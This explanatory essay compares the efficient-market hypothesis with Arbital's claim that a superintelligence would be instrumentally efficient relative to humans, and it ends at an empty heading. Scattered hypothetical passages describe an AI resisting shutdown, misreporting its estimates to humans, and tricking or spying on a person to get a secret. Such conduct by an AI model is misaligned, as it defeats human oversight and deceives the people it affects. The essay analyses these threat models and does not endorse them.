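# Instrumental efficiency of superintelligence and the analogy to market efficiency

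## What does it mean to call a market efficient?

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, to be instrumentally efficient. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans when no human can think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks. The idea comes from finance, where economists have long argued that an ordinary investor cannot point to easy profit in a heavily traded stock because somebody better informed would already have taken it. How much this comparison supports the claim about AI depends on what economists mean by an efficient market and why they expect to find one.

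### Price, value and risk

The price of a share is what a buyer and a seller agree to trade it for. Its value is what its future payments are worth to its holder. Nobody knows those payments in advance, so calculating the value requires a theory of choice under uncertainty. The standard theory is expected utility, in which an agent assigns a value to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results.

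A share that will pay either $144 or $64 in a year, with equal odds, and nothing after that, has an average payment of $104. Suppose a cautious investor has only $100, and her utility is the square root of the money she ends up with, so $144 gives her 12 and $64 gives her 8. Her expected utility from spending all $100 on the share is 10, the same as from keeping the money. So she will pay at most $100, and the $4 difference between that price and the average payment is her reward for bearing the risk.

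A mispricing is a gap between an asset's price and the value of what it pays. If a share trades at $90 while investors value it at $100, the mispricing is $10. Arbitrage means buying an asset at one price and selling the same or a similar asset at a higher price. If the share trades at $90 in New York and $93 in London, a trader who buys in New York and sells in London makes $3 per share, regardless of what the company later pays. In practice, the two assets usually differ a little and the gap may widen before it closes, so arbitrage needs capital and carries risk.

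### How trading uses up a profit

Suppose the share trades at $100 and one trader learns that a lawsuit against the company will collapse, which makes the share worth $110. She first buys from the owners who are willing to sell at $100. Once their shares are gone, she has to offer $101, then $102, and her gain on each further share shrinks from $10 to $9 to $8. Her buying pushes the price up to $110, the value that only she knew, and she stops there because she has nothing left to gain.

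She will seldom get that far alone. Krause (2024) points out in *Market efficiency* that informed investors move prices when they trade, which reveals some of their information to everyone else and reduces their profits. Rivals notice the rise, guess the reason and start bidding too. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, the economist John Cochrane explains that competing traders bid the price up until it fully reflects the signal. A man who reads about the lawsuit the next morning is right about the company but can't profit from what he knows, because the price already reflects it.

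The same process lowers a price that is too high, provided that traders can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Thaler (1999), in *The End of Behavioral Finance*, imagined two assets, X and Y, that are worth the same, and some investors who wrongly think X is worth more. His conditions for the two prices to match anyway included that the mistaken investors not control too much of the money and that the market allow costless short selling. Competition alone therefore does not guarantee a correct price, because the investors who know better also need enough money and a way to bet against the error.

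### The hypothesis and its information set

*Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* (Cochrane and Moskowitz) traces the idea of market efficiency from Louis Bachelier, who in 1900 treated speculation as a game with an expected profit of zero, through Paul Samuelson's proof that price changes should be unpredictable, to Eugene Fama. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), Fama gave the idea its modern form by calling a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" available information.

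Fama conceded at once that the phrase was too general to test, and he made it more exact. Let Φ stand for some body of information. Work out the return that investors would expect from a share given Φ and given the share's risk, and let z be the amount by which the actual return turns out higher or lower. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E(z | Φ) = 0,

that is, if the average surprise is zero for anyone who knows Φ and nothing more. No trading rule built on Φ alone can then expect more than the normal return. The zero is an average, and in any given week z may be very large.

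The efficient-market hypothesis is therefore a family of claims, one for each choice of Φ. Fama sorted the existing tests into three forms, and partly widened and renamed them two decades later.

| Form | Information in Φ | A rule that should earn nothing extra | Fama's label in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices and returns | Buy what went up yesterday | Tests for return predictability (now also from dividend yields, interest rates and the like) |
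| Semi-strong | All public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits | Buy after a good annual report | Event studies |
| Strong | All information, private knowledge included | Buy on what only the managers know | Tests for private information |

In 1970 Fama saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong one. He called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true. Better data later revealed small departures even from the weak form. *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (Fama 1991) reports work by Conrad and Kaul on the correlation between one week's return and the next. Between 1962 and 1985, this correlation was 0.09 for the largest tenth of New York stocks and around 0.3 for portfolios of the smallest stocks. Part of the higher figure is an artefact, because small stocks trade so rarely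 that their recorded prices lag behind the news. The pattern still fits the idea that a stock's price is less predictable when more traders compete over it.

Decades later, Fama disowned the three labels. He told the interviewer Joseph Walker, in *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that they described kinds of test and that the better question is the one in the title. He said the market is efficient for the general public but not for an insider with special information, and that a very small fraction of professional investors show signs of knowing anything that the price does not already contain. Efficiency in this sense is a relation between a market and a particular observer, so the same price can be efficient for one person while another can profit by trading at it.

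Unlike the account so far, Michael Jensen's 1978 version of efficiency allows for costs. In his version, prices reflect information up to the point where the marginal benefit of acting on it no longer exceeds the marginal cost. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey, *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), calls this weaker but economically more realistic. In the lawsuit example, suppose that fees and research cost the trader $2 for every share she buys. She will stop buying at $108, which leaves the share mispriced by $2. The market is still efficient in Jensen's sense, because the $2 gain on one more share would only cover her costs. A friction is any cost, risk or constraint that reduces the apparent gain in this way.

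Fama accepted Jensen's version as the more sensible one. He wrote that the extreme 1970 version is surely false, since information and trading always cost something, but he kept it as a benchmark because it spared him from deciding which costs are reasonable. Momentum shows the difference between the two. Shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising for a short while. Fama told Walker that this was one of the embarrassments of market efficiency, but that he had seen no evidence of professional managers who could effectively gain from it. A pattern that exists in the data but that nobody can profit from after costs contradicts the 1970 version but not Jensen's. This makes Jensen's version harder to test, because unless somebody measures the costs independently, a defender can explain away any lasting mispricing by assuming that they are large.

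### Unpredictable errors and right prices

An efficient price can still be badly wrong. Cochrane argues in his essay for Chicago Booth that a crash does not refute the efficient market hypothesis as long as nobody could have predicted it.

A reader's comment on a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), contains a neat illustration. A coin of unknown bias has come up heads nine times running, and traders deal in a contract that pays $1 if a later toss is heads. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the fair price is 10/11 of a dollar, about 91 cents. Say that the contract concerns the eleventh toss, so that traders see the tenth one first. Heads on the tenth would raise the fair price to 11/12, and tails would lower it to 10/12. Weighting the two by their chances gives

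(10/11 × 11/12) + (1/11 × 10/12) = 10/11,

which is today's price. Traders can be confident that heads is coming and still have no idea which way, on average, the price will go. If the eleventh toss is tails, the contract they valued at 91 cents pays nothing. The error was huge, and no one was in a position to say beforehand which way it would fall.

Richard Thaler, a leading critic of the efficient market hypothesis, split market efficiency into two components in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton. The first, "No Free Lunch", is that nobody can predict prices, so it is not easy to make money. Thaler agreed that this is largely true. The second, "Price Is Right", is that an asset's price matches its intrinsic value. People often wrongly treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

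In the 1980s, Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers built models, which Fama discusses, showing that a share's price can be far from its value even when its returns are almost unpredictable. If a share is worth a steady $100 but its price has drifted to $120, and the gap closes by 1% a week on average, the expected fall over the next week is 20 cents. Ordinary weekly swings are a few dollars, so tests on weekly returns would find almost no sign of it. The gap would take more than a year to halve, so anyone who knew the share was 20% overpriced and traded on it would face a long wait, through ups and downs in the price, for a modest gain.

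Swings of this kind should show up over longer periods as a tendency for several good years to precede several bad ones. Fama and Kenneth French looked for this tendency in American stocks from 1926 to 1985 and found correlations of about −0.25 to −0.4 between returns in successive periods of three to five years. When they left out the years 1926 to 1940, the strong correlations disappeared. Sixty years of prices contain only about a dozen separate five-year periods, too few to tell whether the pattern is real.

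A market can also be called efficient if it puts an economy's capital to its best use. An informationally efficient market need not do this, and *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* treats the two kinds of efficiency as distinct.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

We can call a return abnormal only if we first say what a normal return would be. An economist who studies thousands of shares like the earlier one, which costs $100 and pays $104 on average, will find that they gain 4% a year. If he assumes that investors are indifferent to risk, he will conclude that the market underprices each share by $4. If he assumes they have the cautious buyer's square-root utility, he will conclude that $100 is exactly right. Both conclusions are consistent with the same returns, so more data of the same kind would not help him choose between them.

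Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Researchers can test market efficiency only in combination with a model of what prices should be, and when the combination fails, either part may be wrong. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* discusses the best-known case, the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market as a whole. Researchers have found evidence against the combination of this model and market efficiency, but they cannot tell from it whether the market misprices shares or the model misdescribes risk. Schwert (2002) therefore writes in *Anomalies and Market Efficiency* that an anomaly indicates either profit opportunities or an inadequate pricing model.

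The problem is worst over long periods. By 1991 some estimates put the predictable part of stock returns over two to ten years at as much as 40% of their variance. That could mean irrational bubbles, or it could mean that investors sensibly demand higher returns in bad times. Fama leaned towards the second reading but admitted that the tests did not establish it. Over a day or two the choice of model hardly matters, because a normal return of 10% a year is only about 0.04% per trading day, which is trivial beside a 5% jump on an earnings report. Fama therefore regarded event studies, which track prices around such announcements, as the most direct evidence on efficiency, and he judged them mostly supportive. Fund managers do not systematically beat a passive, well-diversified portfolio, as Cochrane says, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether a given manager's record reflects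 knowledge, luck or extra risk again depends on the model. Fama called the newer findings on this point murky.

Writers on AI borrowed the idea because it lets people say something definite about a mind that knows far more than they do. An investor who knows little about General Motors can still doubt that he can foresee a rise in its stock, because better-informed people are already trading on whatever has occurred to him. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this example and applies the same reasoning to a highly advanced agent. The agent may well be wrong, as prices often are, but a human who believes he has spotted its mistake should expect that it has already taken his reason into account. The entry applies this to the agent's choices as well as its estimates, so a human could not expect to improve on its strategy,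 given its own preferences and the options open to it.

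## What is the claim that a superintelligence is efficient relative to humans?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The definition has one part about the agent's estimates and another about its choices. Arbital calls an agent simply "efficient" if it satisfies both parts relative to all of humanity and in every domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a list of the abilities that would make an AI system powerful enough to worry about, claims that a general superintelligence would be efficient relative to humans in every domain.

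### Estimates and choices

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If some line of reasoning shows you that the estimate is too high, the superintelligence can follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate.

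*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same example, using the Sun and aliens who are thousands of years ahead of us. A human might expect the aliens to guess about 10% too low because they will overlook how light hydrogen atoms are, but he should assume they have thought of that too.

Let N be the true number, n the agent's estimate, and H everything you know. Then the agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if

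E(N | H, n) = n,

that is, if your own best estimate, once you have heard the agent's, is the same as the agent's. This has the same form as Fama's condition for an efficient market, with your knowledge in the place of Φ. It asks for complete deference. If you had calculated 12 × 10⁵⁶ atoms and the agent tells you 9 × 10⁵⁶, you should not settle on something in between. You should adopt the agent's number, because it has already allowed for whatever made you say 12.

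Instrumental efficiency is the part about choices. Arbital requires that the agent's strategy always achieve at least as much utility or expected utility, under the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Let a be the strategy that the agent picks, U(s) the utility it gets from a strategy s, and S the set of strategies that you can propose and that the agent could carry out. Then

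E(U(a)) ≥ E(U(s)) for every s in S.

Efficiency is judged by the agent's own utility function, so failing to cure a disease doesn't make an AI inefficient if it only wants to win at chess. But calculating expected utility also requires probabilities, and Arbital does not specify whose. Suppose an agent has one try to open a safe with a three-digit code. It considers all 1,000 codes equally likely and enters 208, while the safe's owner knows the code is 417. By the agent's probabilities, 208 was as good as anything the owner could have proposed, but by the owner's probabilities, 417 was certain to work and 208 was certain to fail.

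If we used the agent's probabilities, the definition would let almost anything through. A gambler who is convinced that 7 is his lucky number maximises his expected winnings, as he sees them, every time he bets on it, and everyone else at the table can see that he is wasting his money. So the expectation has to be the observer's. The observer should also take the agent's choice into account, because the choice of a capable agent is evidence about which strategies are good. With both changes the condition becomes

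E(U(a) | H, a) ≥ E(U(s) | H, a) for every s in S,

where the a after the bar means that you know what the agent chose. Under this condition the agent at the safe is inefficient relative to the owner and efficient relative to people who know nothing about the code.

### Relative to whom, and at what?

Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, is instrumentally efficient at chess relative to most people. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that when he makes a move that looks bad to you, you look at the board again to find out what you missed, rather than celebrate his blunder. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. He may well make losing moves against Stockfish, but those moves are still efficient relative to you, because you could not have found better ones for him without help.

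An opponent is efficient relative to you only if it is so much better than you that, when one of its moves looks wrong to you, the most likely explanation is that your analysis is wrong. A moderately stronger opponent will usually beat you but will still make some blunders that you correctly recognise.

This deference also applies only to chess. Carlsen's skill at the game is no reason to trust his stock tips, and, as the same page notes, no living person has a worldwide reputation for never doing anything stupid in general. That makes the claim about superintelligence hard to picture, since we would have to treat an agent's every decision, on any subject, the way an amateur treats Carlsen's moves.

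Whether a player is efficient relative to someone also depends on that person's tools. Carlsen is efficient relative to an amateur playing alone, but not relative to one who can spot his mistakes by running Stockfish on a phone. Arbital's full claim covers human institutions as well as individuals, which presumably includes their computers and libraries. Its claim about chess programs is much more cautious, treating them as efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to think.

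### Luck and systematic prediction

Arbital's general definition of efficiency rules out errors that you can *systematically predict*, which still allows you to do better occasionally by luck. Its definition of instrumental efficiency doesn't allow this, because it requires a strategy at least as good as *the best one you can think of*.

In a variant of the safe example, nobody knows the code, and the agent enters 208 and fails. If all eight billion people on Earth had each proposed a code at random, about eight million would have been right, and each of them would have had a better strategy than the agent's. But nobody could have known beforehand which eight million were right, so the agent made no error that anyone could systematically predict. Similarly, some investors beat the market by luck every year, and this does not make the market inefficient.

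Arbital's definition allows for this by accepting expected utility in place of utility, since every guess at an unknown code has the same expected value. But now consider a man who feels certain, for no good reason, that the code is 112. By his expectation the agent made a mistake. We don't want to call the agent inefficient on his account, and the word "systematically" is what excludes him. Let him name a code for each of a thousand safes, and he will open about one. The useful test is therefore a rule that somebody states in advance and then applies to many cases. If r is the strategy that the rule recommends in a given case, the agent passes when

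the average of U(r) − U(a) is zero or less

for every rule that humans can come up with. This is the counterpart of Fama's requirement that no trading rule earn more than the normal return. The rule has to come first. If a thousand people each try their own rule on one safe, one of them will probably look like a genius afterwards.

Luck matters more when people can check their guesses. Suppose an agent looks at a million random designs for a pump and keeps the best. Another random design has about a one-in-a-million chance of being better, so if eight billion people each think of one, about 8,000 of their designs will beat the agent's. These designs help only if people can recognise them. If an easy and reliable test exists, people can find a better design every time, and the agent is predictably worse than humanity as a whole even though it is efficient relative to each person alone. Where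 proposals are easy to check, an agent must therefore search better than everybody put together to be efficient relative to humanity.

### When the agent seems to make a mistake

Yudkowsky often illustrates his arguments with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone tells you that the AI would buy wire from existing factories, with which it could expect to make a billion paperclips. You notice that it could expect to make three billion by building its own wire mills. According to Arbital, you should strongly predict that it won't buy the wire. If it does, either the mills have a flaw you overlooked or buying wire yields more paperclips than you thought.

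This doesn't justify predicting that it will build the mills, because it may have found a third strategy that beats both. You can only infer what an efficient agent won't do. That is still useful in an argument, because people often say an AI would follow a plan that their listeners can improve on.

The film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* contains a plan of this kind. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Ultron, the film's AI villain, tries to exterminate life on Earth by attaching rockets to a city, lifting it into the sky, and dropping it like a meteor. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, whether Ultron could have chosen more effective methods. Its answer was a long list that included an engineered virus. An agent that was efficient relative to the film's audience would not have used a plan that much of the audience could improve on.

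How much you should doubt yourself when an agent's choice looks wrong depends on how sure you were that it was efficient. Suppose you are 90% sure that the mills are better than the wire and 95% sure that the agent is efficient. An efficient agent always takes the better of the two, and we can assume that an inefficient one picks either with equal chance. You then see it buy the wire. The chance of seeing this was

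0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.12.

Of this, 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.0225 comes from cases where the mills really were better. So your confidence in the mills should fall from 90% to about 19%, and your confidence that the agent is efficient should fall from 95% to about 79%. If you had initially been only 50% sure that the agent was efficient, you would still be 75% confident in the mills. The inference is therefore a poor way to convince somebody who doubts that the agent is efficient, since the agent's choice will mostly lower their confidence in the agent rather than in the mills.

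The calculation leaves out another explanation, which is that you may be wrong about what the agent wants. An AI that buys expensive wire may have a reason to keep the wire factories in business, in which case its choice is no evidence about the mills.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* shows how to make the paperclip inference without imagining a human-like mind. It replaces the paperclip maximiser with a time machine that has no intentions or feelings and is connected to an output channel. For every possible output, the machine checks how many paperclips will exist in the future as a result, then produces the output that leads to the most.

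Arbital offers the picture of a time machine to readers who might otherwise imagine explaining to the AI that humans are productive, and that it would get more paperclips by trading with them than by turning them into paperclips. Nobody tries to persuade a time machine, so these readers have to ask which future contains more paperclips. Trade with humans favours a future only if it really leads to more of them.

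The same page compares chess engines from 1985 and 2015. A 1985 engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and it might have habits that a human could notice and use to explain its moves, such as moving its queen more often than it needed to. By 2015, an ordinary player without a computer could find no such habit and could explain a move only by saying that it made a win more likely. Arbital describes a policy like this as unbiased in the statistical sense, relative to any kind of bias that we can detect.

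The time machine metaphor exaggerates what an agent can do, and Arbital warns against using it to judge an agent's abilities. A time machine could produce a 4,096-bit encryption key at once, because it would have information about which key works. An agent without one would face about 10¹²³³ candidates if it had to try them one by one. The time machine would also open the safe on the first attempt. It meets the demanding version of instrumental efficiency, in which luck counts, but no agent acting under uncertainty could.

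### The argument for the claim

The main argument uses the example of a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Any reasoning that lets a human predict an error in the estimate is also available to the superintelligence, which can use it to remove the error. In a market, other traders correct such errors, but a superintelligence has to correct its own.

An agent can be better than humans without being efficient relative to them. For example, an agent's estimates might always be exactly 1% too high, while human estimates are off by about 20% in either direction. The agent is far more accurate, but it is inefficient relative to humans because a human who notices the pattern can correct for the 1% and get the right answer every time.

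A comment on Arbital's entry tries to close this gap by treating the prediction of one's own errors as one more task at which a superintelligence is better. It makes two assumptions:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias that it knew of.
2. Superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions.

Now suppose that a human can predict some remaining error in a superintelligence's work. By the second assumption the superintelligence can predict it too. By the first it would then have corrected the error, so the error would not have remained. Hence no human can predict such an error. (The comment's last line says that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", which is plainly a slip for the opposite.)

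The proof is valid only on a strong reading of "better". If the superintelligence predicts a thousand of its own errors and misses one that a human catches, it is still much better than humans at the task, but the human has found an error. To exclude that case, the second assumption must say that a superintelligence can predict *every* one of its errors that any human can predict, which is very close to the conclusion. Adding "by definition" doesn't help much, since the question then becomes whether a given machine is a superintelligence. Still, the proof shows that to be efficient, a machine would need to find flaws in its own work at least as thoroughly as all outside critics can.

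The comment deals with estimates. To get from there to choices, let K be everything the agent knows, and suppose that K includes everything you know. For each strategy s the agent correctly works out V(s) = E(U(s) | K), its expected utility given all that knowledge. It does this for every strategy in S, as well as any others it has thought of, and picks the strategy a for which V is highest. So V(a) is at least as large as V(s). You know only H, which is a part of K, so your best estimate of what a strategy is worth is an average of the values that the agent might have calculated. Therefore

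E(U(a) − U(s) | H) = E(V(a) − V(s) | H) ≥ 0,

and you cannot expect to do better with s. The result still holds after you see which strategy the agent picked, because the agent knew that too.

To be efficient relative to you, an agent has to consider every strategy you can propose, know everything you know, turn this knowledge into correct expectations, and act on them.

### Where the premises can fail

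Arbital's entry names two requirements. The agent's hypotheses must include all the useful ones that humans have, since otherwise the truth would sometimes be something that we had considered and the agent had not. The agent must also be able to conceive of every useful strategy that humans can.

For the derivation above to hold, the agent must be able to conceive of a strategy and must also evaluate it before it has to act. A chess player, for example, can lose by overlooking a move he knows how to make. The agent could do without a complete search if it could show that whole classes of strategies are inferior, as a good chess player dismisses most legal moves at a glance, but those dismissals would have to be right.

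Efficiency is different from cognitive uncontainability, Arbital's term for an AI whose options in some domain we cannot effectively imagine or search. In the strong form, we might not recognise the AI's solution even if somebody showed it to us beforehand, just as a person in the 11th century could not have understood the blueprint for an air conditioner. Such an AI could still overlook a simple plan that a human would find. Conversely, a perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient relative to everyone but never makes a move we could not have foreseen. Evidence that a superintelligence would surprise us is therefore not evidence that we could not improve on its choices, or vice versa.

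Private information is a harder problem, because no amount of thinking solves it. The owner of the safe is no cleverer than the agent, but she knows the code. The agent can reduce her advantage, for example by learning that many people use their birthdays, searching her emails, or tricking her into revealing the code. If she drew the code at random and told nobody, the agent cannot work it out from anything else it knows.

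Taken literally, efficiency relative to all of humanity covers private knowledge too, like the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, which Fama called extreme. Arbital's comparison with the stock market is more modest, since it concerns people who think they can predict large price changes from public information. The corresponding claim about AI would be that humans cannot beat a superintelligence by using knowledge it has or can obtain. This claim is much easier to defend, and it leaves people with an advantage wherever they can keep information from the AI.

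The assumption that an agent corrects the errors it knows about is almost trivially true of beliefs. If you believe that your estimate is 10% too high, then your real estimate is already lower. The assumption is less secure for actions. A man may know that flying is safer than driving and still drive across the country because he is afraid of planes. An AI system could have a similar fault if its training had produced habits that its reasoning could not override. Whether it could repair them would depend on how far it could change its own workings. The effort of correcting an error may also outweigh the benefit, in which case an agent that leaves the error alone is efficient in the sense that Jensen applies to markets.

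An agent's beliefs can differ from what it tells us. If the agent benefits when humans think a number is low, it may understate that number. A human who understands its motives could then predict the direction of the error in its announcement, even though the estimate the agent acts on may have no bias that the human could find.

Finally, a human's prediction can change the thing predicted. Suppose the agent puts the chance that a certain bank will fail this month at 1%. A famous investor declares that this is far too low, and the bank fails because her remark frightens all the depositors into withdrawing their money. She predicted the agent's error correctly, but only because her prediction caused the failure. If the agent could have foreseen her remark, it would have allowed for the panic. If it could not, she had private information about what she was going to say, as in the example of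 the safe.

A different version has no such solution. Suppose the agent has to announce the probability p that a man will raise his hand, and he has decided to raise it if p is below one half and keep it down otherwise. If the agent announces 30%, he raises his hand. If it announces 80%, he doesn't. Whatever it announces will be wrong in a direction that he can predict. Knowing his plan doesn't help the agent, because no correct announcement exists. Strictly speaking, then, an agent that must publish its estimates to people who want to prove it wrong can't be efficient in every domain. The agent can avoid the problem by keeping its estimate to itself. A correct announcement also exists whenever the man's probability of raising his hand varies continuously with p. For example, if that probability were 1 − p, an announcement of 50% would be exactly right.

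### Do safety arguments need so strong a property?

Another commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that the concept is very useful. The entry had used efficiency to argue that corporations are not superintelligences, and Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* also denies that they are efficient in either sense. The commenter replied that he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency, which he took to mean roughly being smarter than humans in every way. He said that people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when humans lose their last advantage. He thought that threshold was fundamental only to how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

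Arbital's own account of when an AI might resist being switched off supports him. The AI would have to know that it is a computer with an off-switch and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if it is switched off. It would also have to plan backwards from its goals to its actions across different domains. An AI could do all this and still make many mistakes that humans would notice. The same page describes efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for several worrying abilities, such as using any tactic a human can think of and anticipating any tactic a human has thought of.

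The objector also argued that the assumption makes the safety problem easier. He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that an agent with no predictable errors would at least not misunderstand what people want. A related comment on *Advanced agent properties* says that discussions of AI safety, including Yudkowsky's, often describe the problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour.

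The reply argued that efficiency is very plausible to expect from enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. It also presented the concept as a short answer to people who claim that an AI will do X to achieve Y when a human can see a better way to achieve it, and as a way to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. But it conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

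The reply added that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. This does not fit the entry it defends. According to the entry, chess programs are far stronger than any human but still make moves that a human might correctly improve on. So a program can be superhuman at chess without being efficient relative to the best human players, and an AI could likewise be superhuman at something more dangerous without being efficient at it.

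The objector seems right on the narrower question of what the arguments require. We can dismiss the story in which the paperclip maximiser buys its wire by assuming only that it would notice the wire mills. Arbital's entry says nearly the same when it explains that the inference assumes an agent not stupid enough to miss what seems obvious to a human after five minutes' thought. Many proposals for outsmarting an AI fail under that modest assumption, because they depend on the AI overlooking something that the people proposing them saw quickly. The claim that *no* human plan could ever outsmart the AI requires the much stronger assumption that it is efficient relative to everyone, including people who know things it has no means of finding out.

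## How far does the comparison between a market and a single agent hold?

The comparison works better for estimates than for choices. A share price is a kind of estimate, like an agent's guess at the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a market doesn't pick a plan and carry it out. Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that asset markets have no analogue of instrumental efficiency, because their prices don't directly select among strategies. His example is that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to create a busy market that produces a nuclear reactor design so good that we would distrust anyone who had claimed beforehand to have a better one.

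### Markets that help to choose

The nearest thing is a conditional market, in which bets count only if a particular event happens. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains how the chair of Tesla's board could use two such markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. People in both markets bet on Tesla's share price six months from now. One market cancels all bets unless the board fires Musk, and the other cancels them unless he stays. If people bet on a higher price in the first market than in the second, the board has a reason to fire him. Making decisions this way is called futarchy.

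A conditional price can be efficient and still mislead the board. Suppose Musk's departure would make no difference to the share price, but the company has an even chance of being in hidden trouble, and the board will fire him only if it discovers the trouble. The shares will be worth $200 if the company is in trouble and $300 if it isn't. Traders who understand this will price the shares at $200 if he is fired and $300 if he stays. Both prices are right, and nobody can profit by betting against them. But the board would be wrong to read the $100 gap as the cost of firing Musk, because the gap only reflects what the firing would reveal about the company. An organisation that makes many such decisions could avoid the problem by making a few of them at random and counting only the bets on those.

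Even then, the traders would only be comparing options that somebody had already listed. They would not suggest a chief executive nobody had considered, let alone design a reactor. An instrumentally efficient agent has to think of good options as well as rank them, and markets offer no precedent for thinking of them.

### Many rivals and one mind

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains why it is so hard to beat the market at pricing large American companies relative to one another over a few months. Trading firms spend millions of dollars to attract people with physics doctorates and pay them far more if they outperform. These people soon find out whether they were right. Someone who spots a systematic error of 1% can earn a billion dollars by correcting it. Thousands of people can try this, and nobody can veto their corrections.

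A single agent has no such rivals, so it must find its errors with the same faculties that produced them. If ten traders each have an even chance of missing an error, and their blind spots are unrelated, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand. Ten copies of one AI system with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time. The agent can check its work by several methods, but this helps only if the methods fail in different cases. In a market, traders who are often wrong also lose money, which reduces their influence on the next price.

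Yudkowsky uses the Bank of Japan to show how an error can last when only one body can correct it. He had concluded from economists' blogs that the bank was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars. When a friend asked how an outsider could claim to know this, Yudkowsky answered that investors already knew the policy was bad and had allowed for it in share prices, so he couldn't profit from knowing it too. Trading wouldn't have changed the policy either. The bank's governors could have changed it, but they wouldn't have received a bonus if the economy grew.

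Soon afterwards, under a new governor, the bank set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, real output had been falling but then grew by 2.3%. A single episode can't establish that the policy caused the growth, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on that.

A superintelligence would resemble the Bank of Japan in having nobody else to correct its choices. Unlike the bank's governors, it would benefit from correcting them, since its choices serve its own goals, and it would not need to raise capital or persuade a committee to do so. The reason that markets are hard to beat therefore doesn't apply to a single agent, and the argument that the agent is efficient has to rest on its motives and its ability to find its own mistakes.

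### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky distinguishes efficient pricing from two properties that people tend to confuse with it. A market is inexploitable if you can't make money from its price movements, even those you can predict. A part of society is adequate at some task if people have already taken all the opportunities above a certain standard, such as every chance to save a life for ten dollars.

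A housing market can be inexploitable without being efficient. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 investors know that the local oil business will probably decline. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up, and the houses sell for $400,000, although the investors expect them to be worth $300,000 in two years. If these were shares, the investors could sell them short and push the price down. But nobody can borrow a house, sell it, and later return an identical one. The investors can only stay out of the market, so the price remains too high and they can't profit from knowing it.

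Someone who already owns a house in the town can exploit the market by selling it at the inflated price. Also, most mispriced houses are priced too high. If a house came up for $200,000, any of the investors could buy it, so bargains disappear quickly.

Adequacy is a stronger property, because a society can leave much good undone without anybody passing up a personal profit. Medical research, for example, needs both a scientist and a funder. If most scientists want citations and most funders want prestige, a cheap treatment that would bring neither may go untested for decades. A scientist or funder who cares only about patients will struggle to find a partner for the work.

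Instrumental efficiency is closer to adequacy than to efficient pricing, since it means that the agent takes every opportunity we could have pointed out. Being inexploitable is much easier, because an agent can achieve it by refusing every offer, even though it then gains nothing. In the medical example, the opportunity goes to waste because no single person has the idea, the money and the motive. A single agent with one set of goals has its knowledge, resources and motives in one place, which gives us some reason to expect it to waste fewer opportunities than a society of equally clever people.

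### Why corporations are not efficient

A corporation looks more like a single agent than a market does, because it makes plans and its owners mostly want one thing, profit. Yudkowsky nevertheless denies on Arbital that corporations are efficient, partly on the evidence of their share prices. A company's shares often jump when it drops a chief executive or policy that many investors had known for years was bad. The old price may well have been the efficient price for a badly run company.

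Knowing about such a mistake doesn't make it profitable to correct. Suppose replacing the chief executive would add $500 million to a company's value, and a campaign to replace him would cost $20 million. An investor who owns 1% of the company would gain only $5 million, so she and every other shareholder of her size leave the campaign to somebody else. A buyer of the whole company could keep the full gain, but he would need an enormous amount of money and owners willing to sell at the old price.

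Yudkowsky also argues that if companies were instrumentally efficient at whatever we paid them to do, we could get the best reactor that humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract. Economic theory doesn't predict this. Competition drives out only the firms that do worse than their rivals, so a mistake that a whole industry makes can last for a long time. Likewise, if an AI system beat other systems in training, that shows only that it made fewer or less serious mistakes than they did.

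### Two traders and one market

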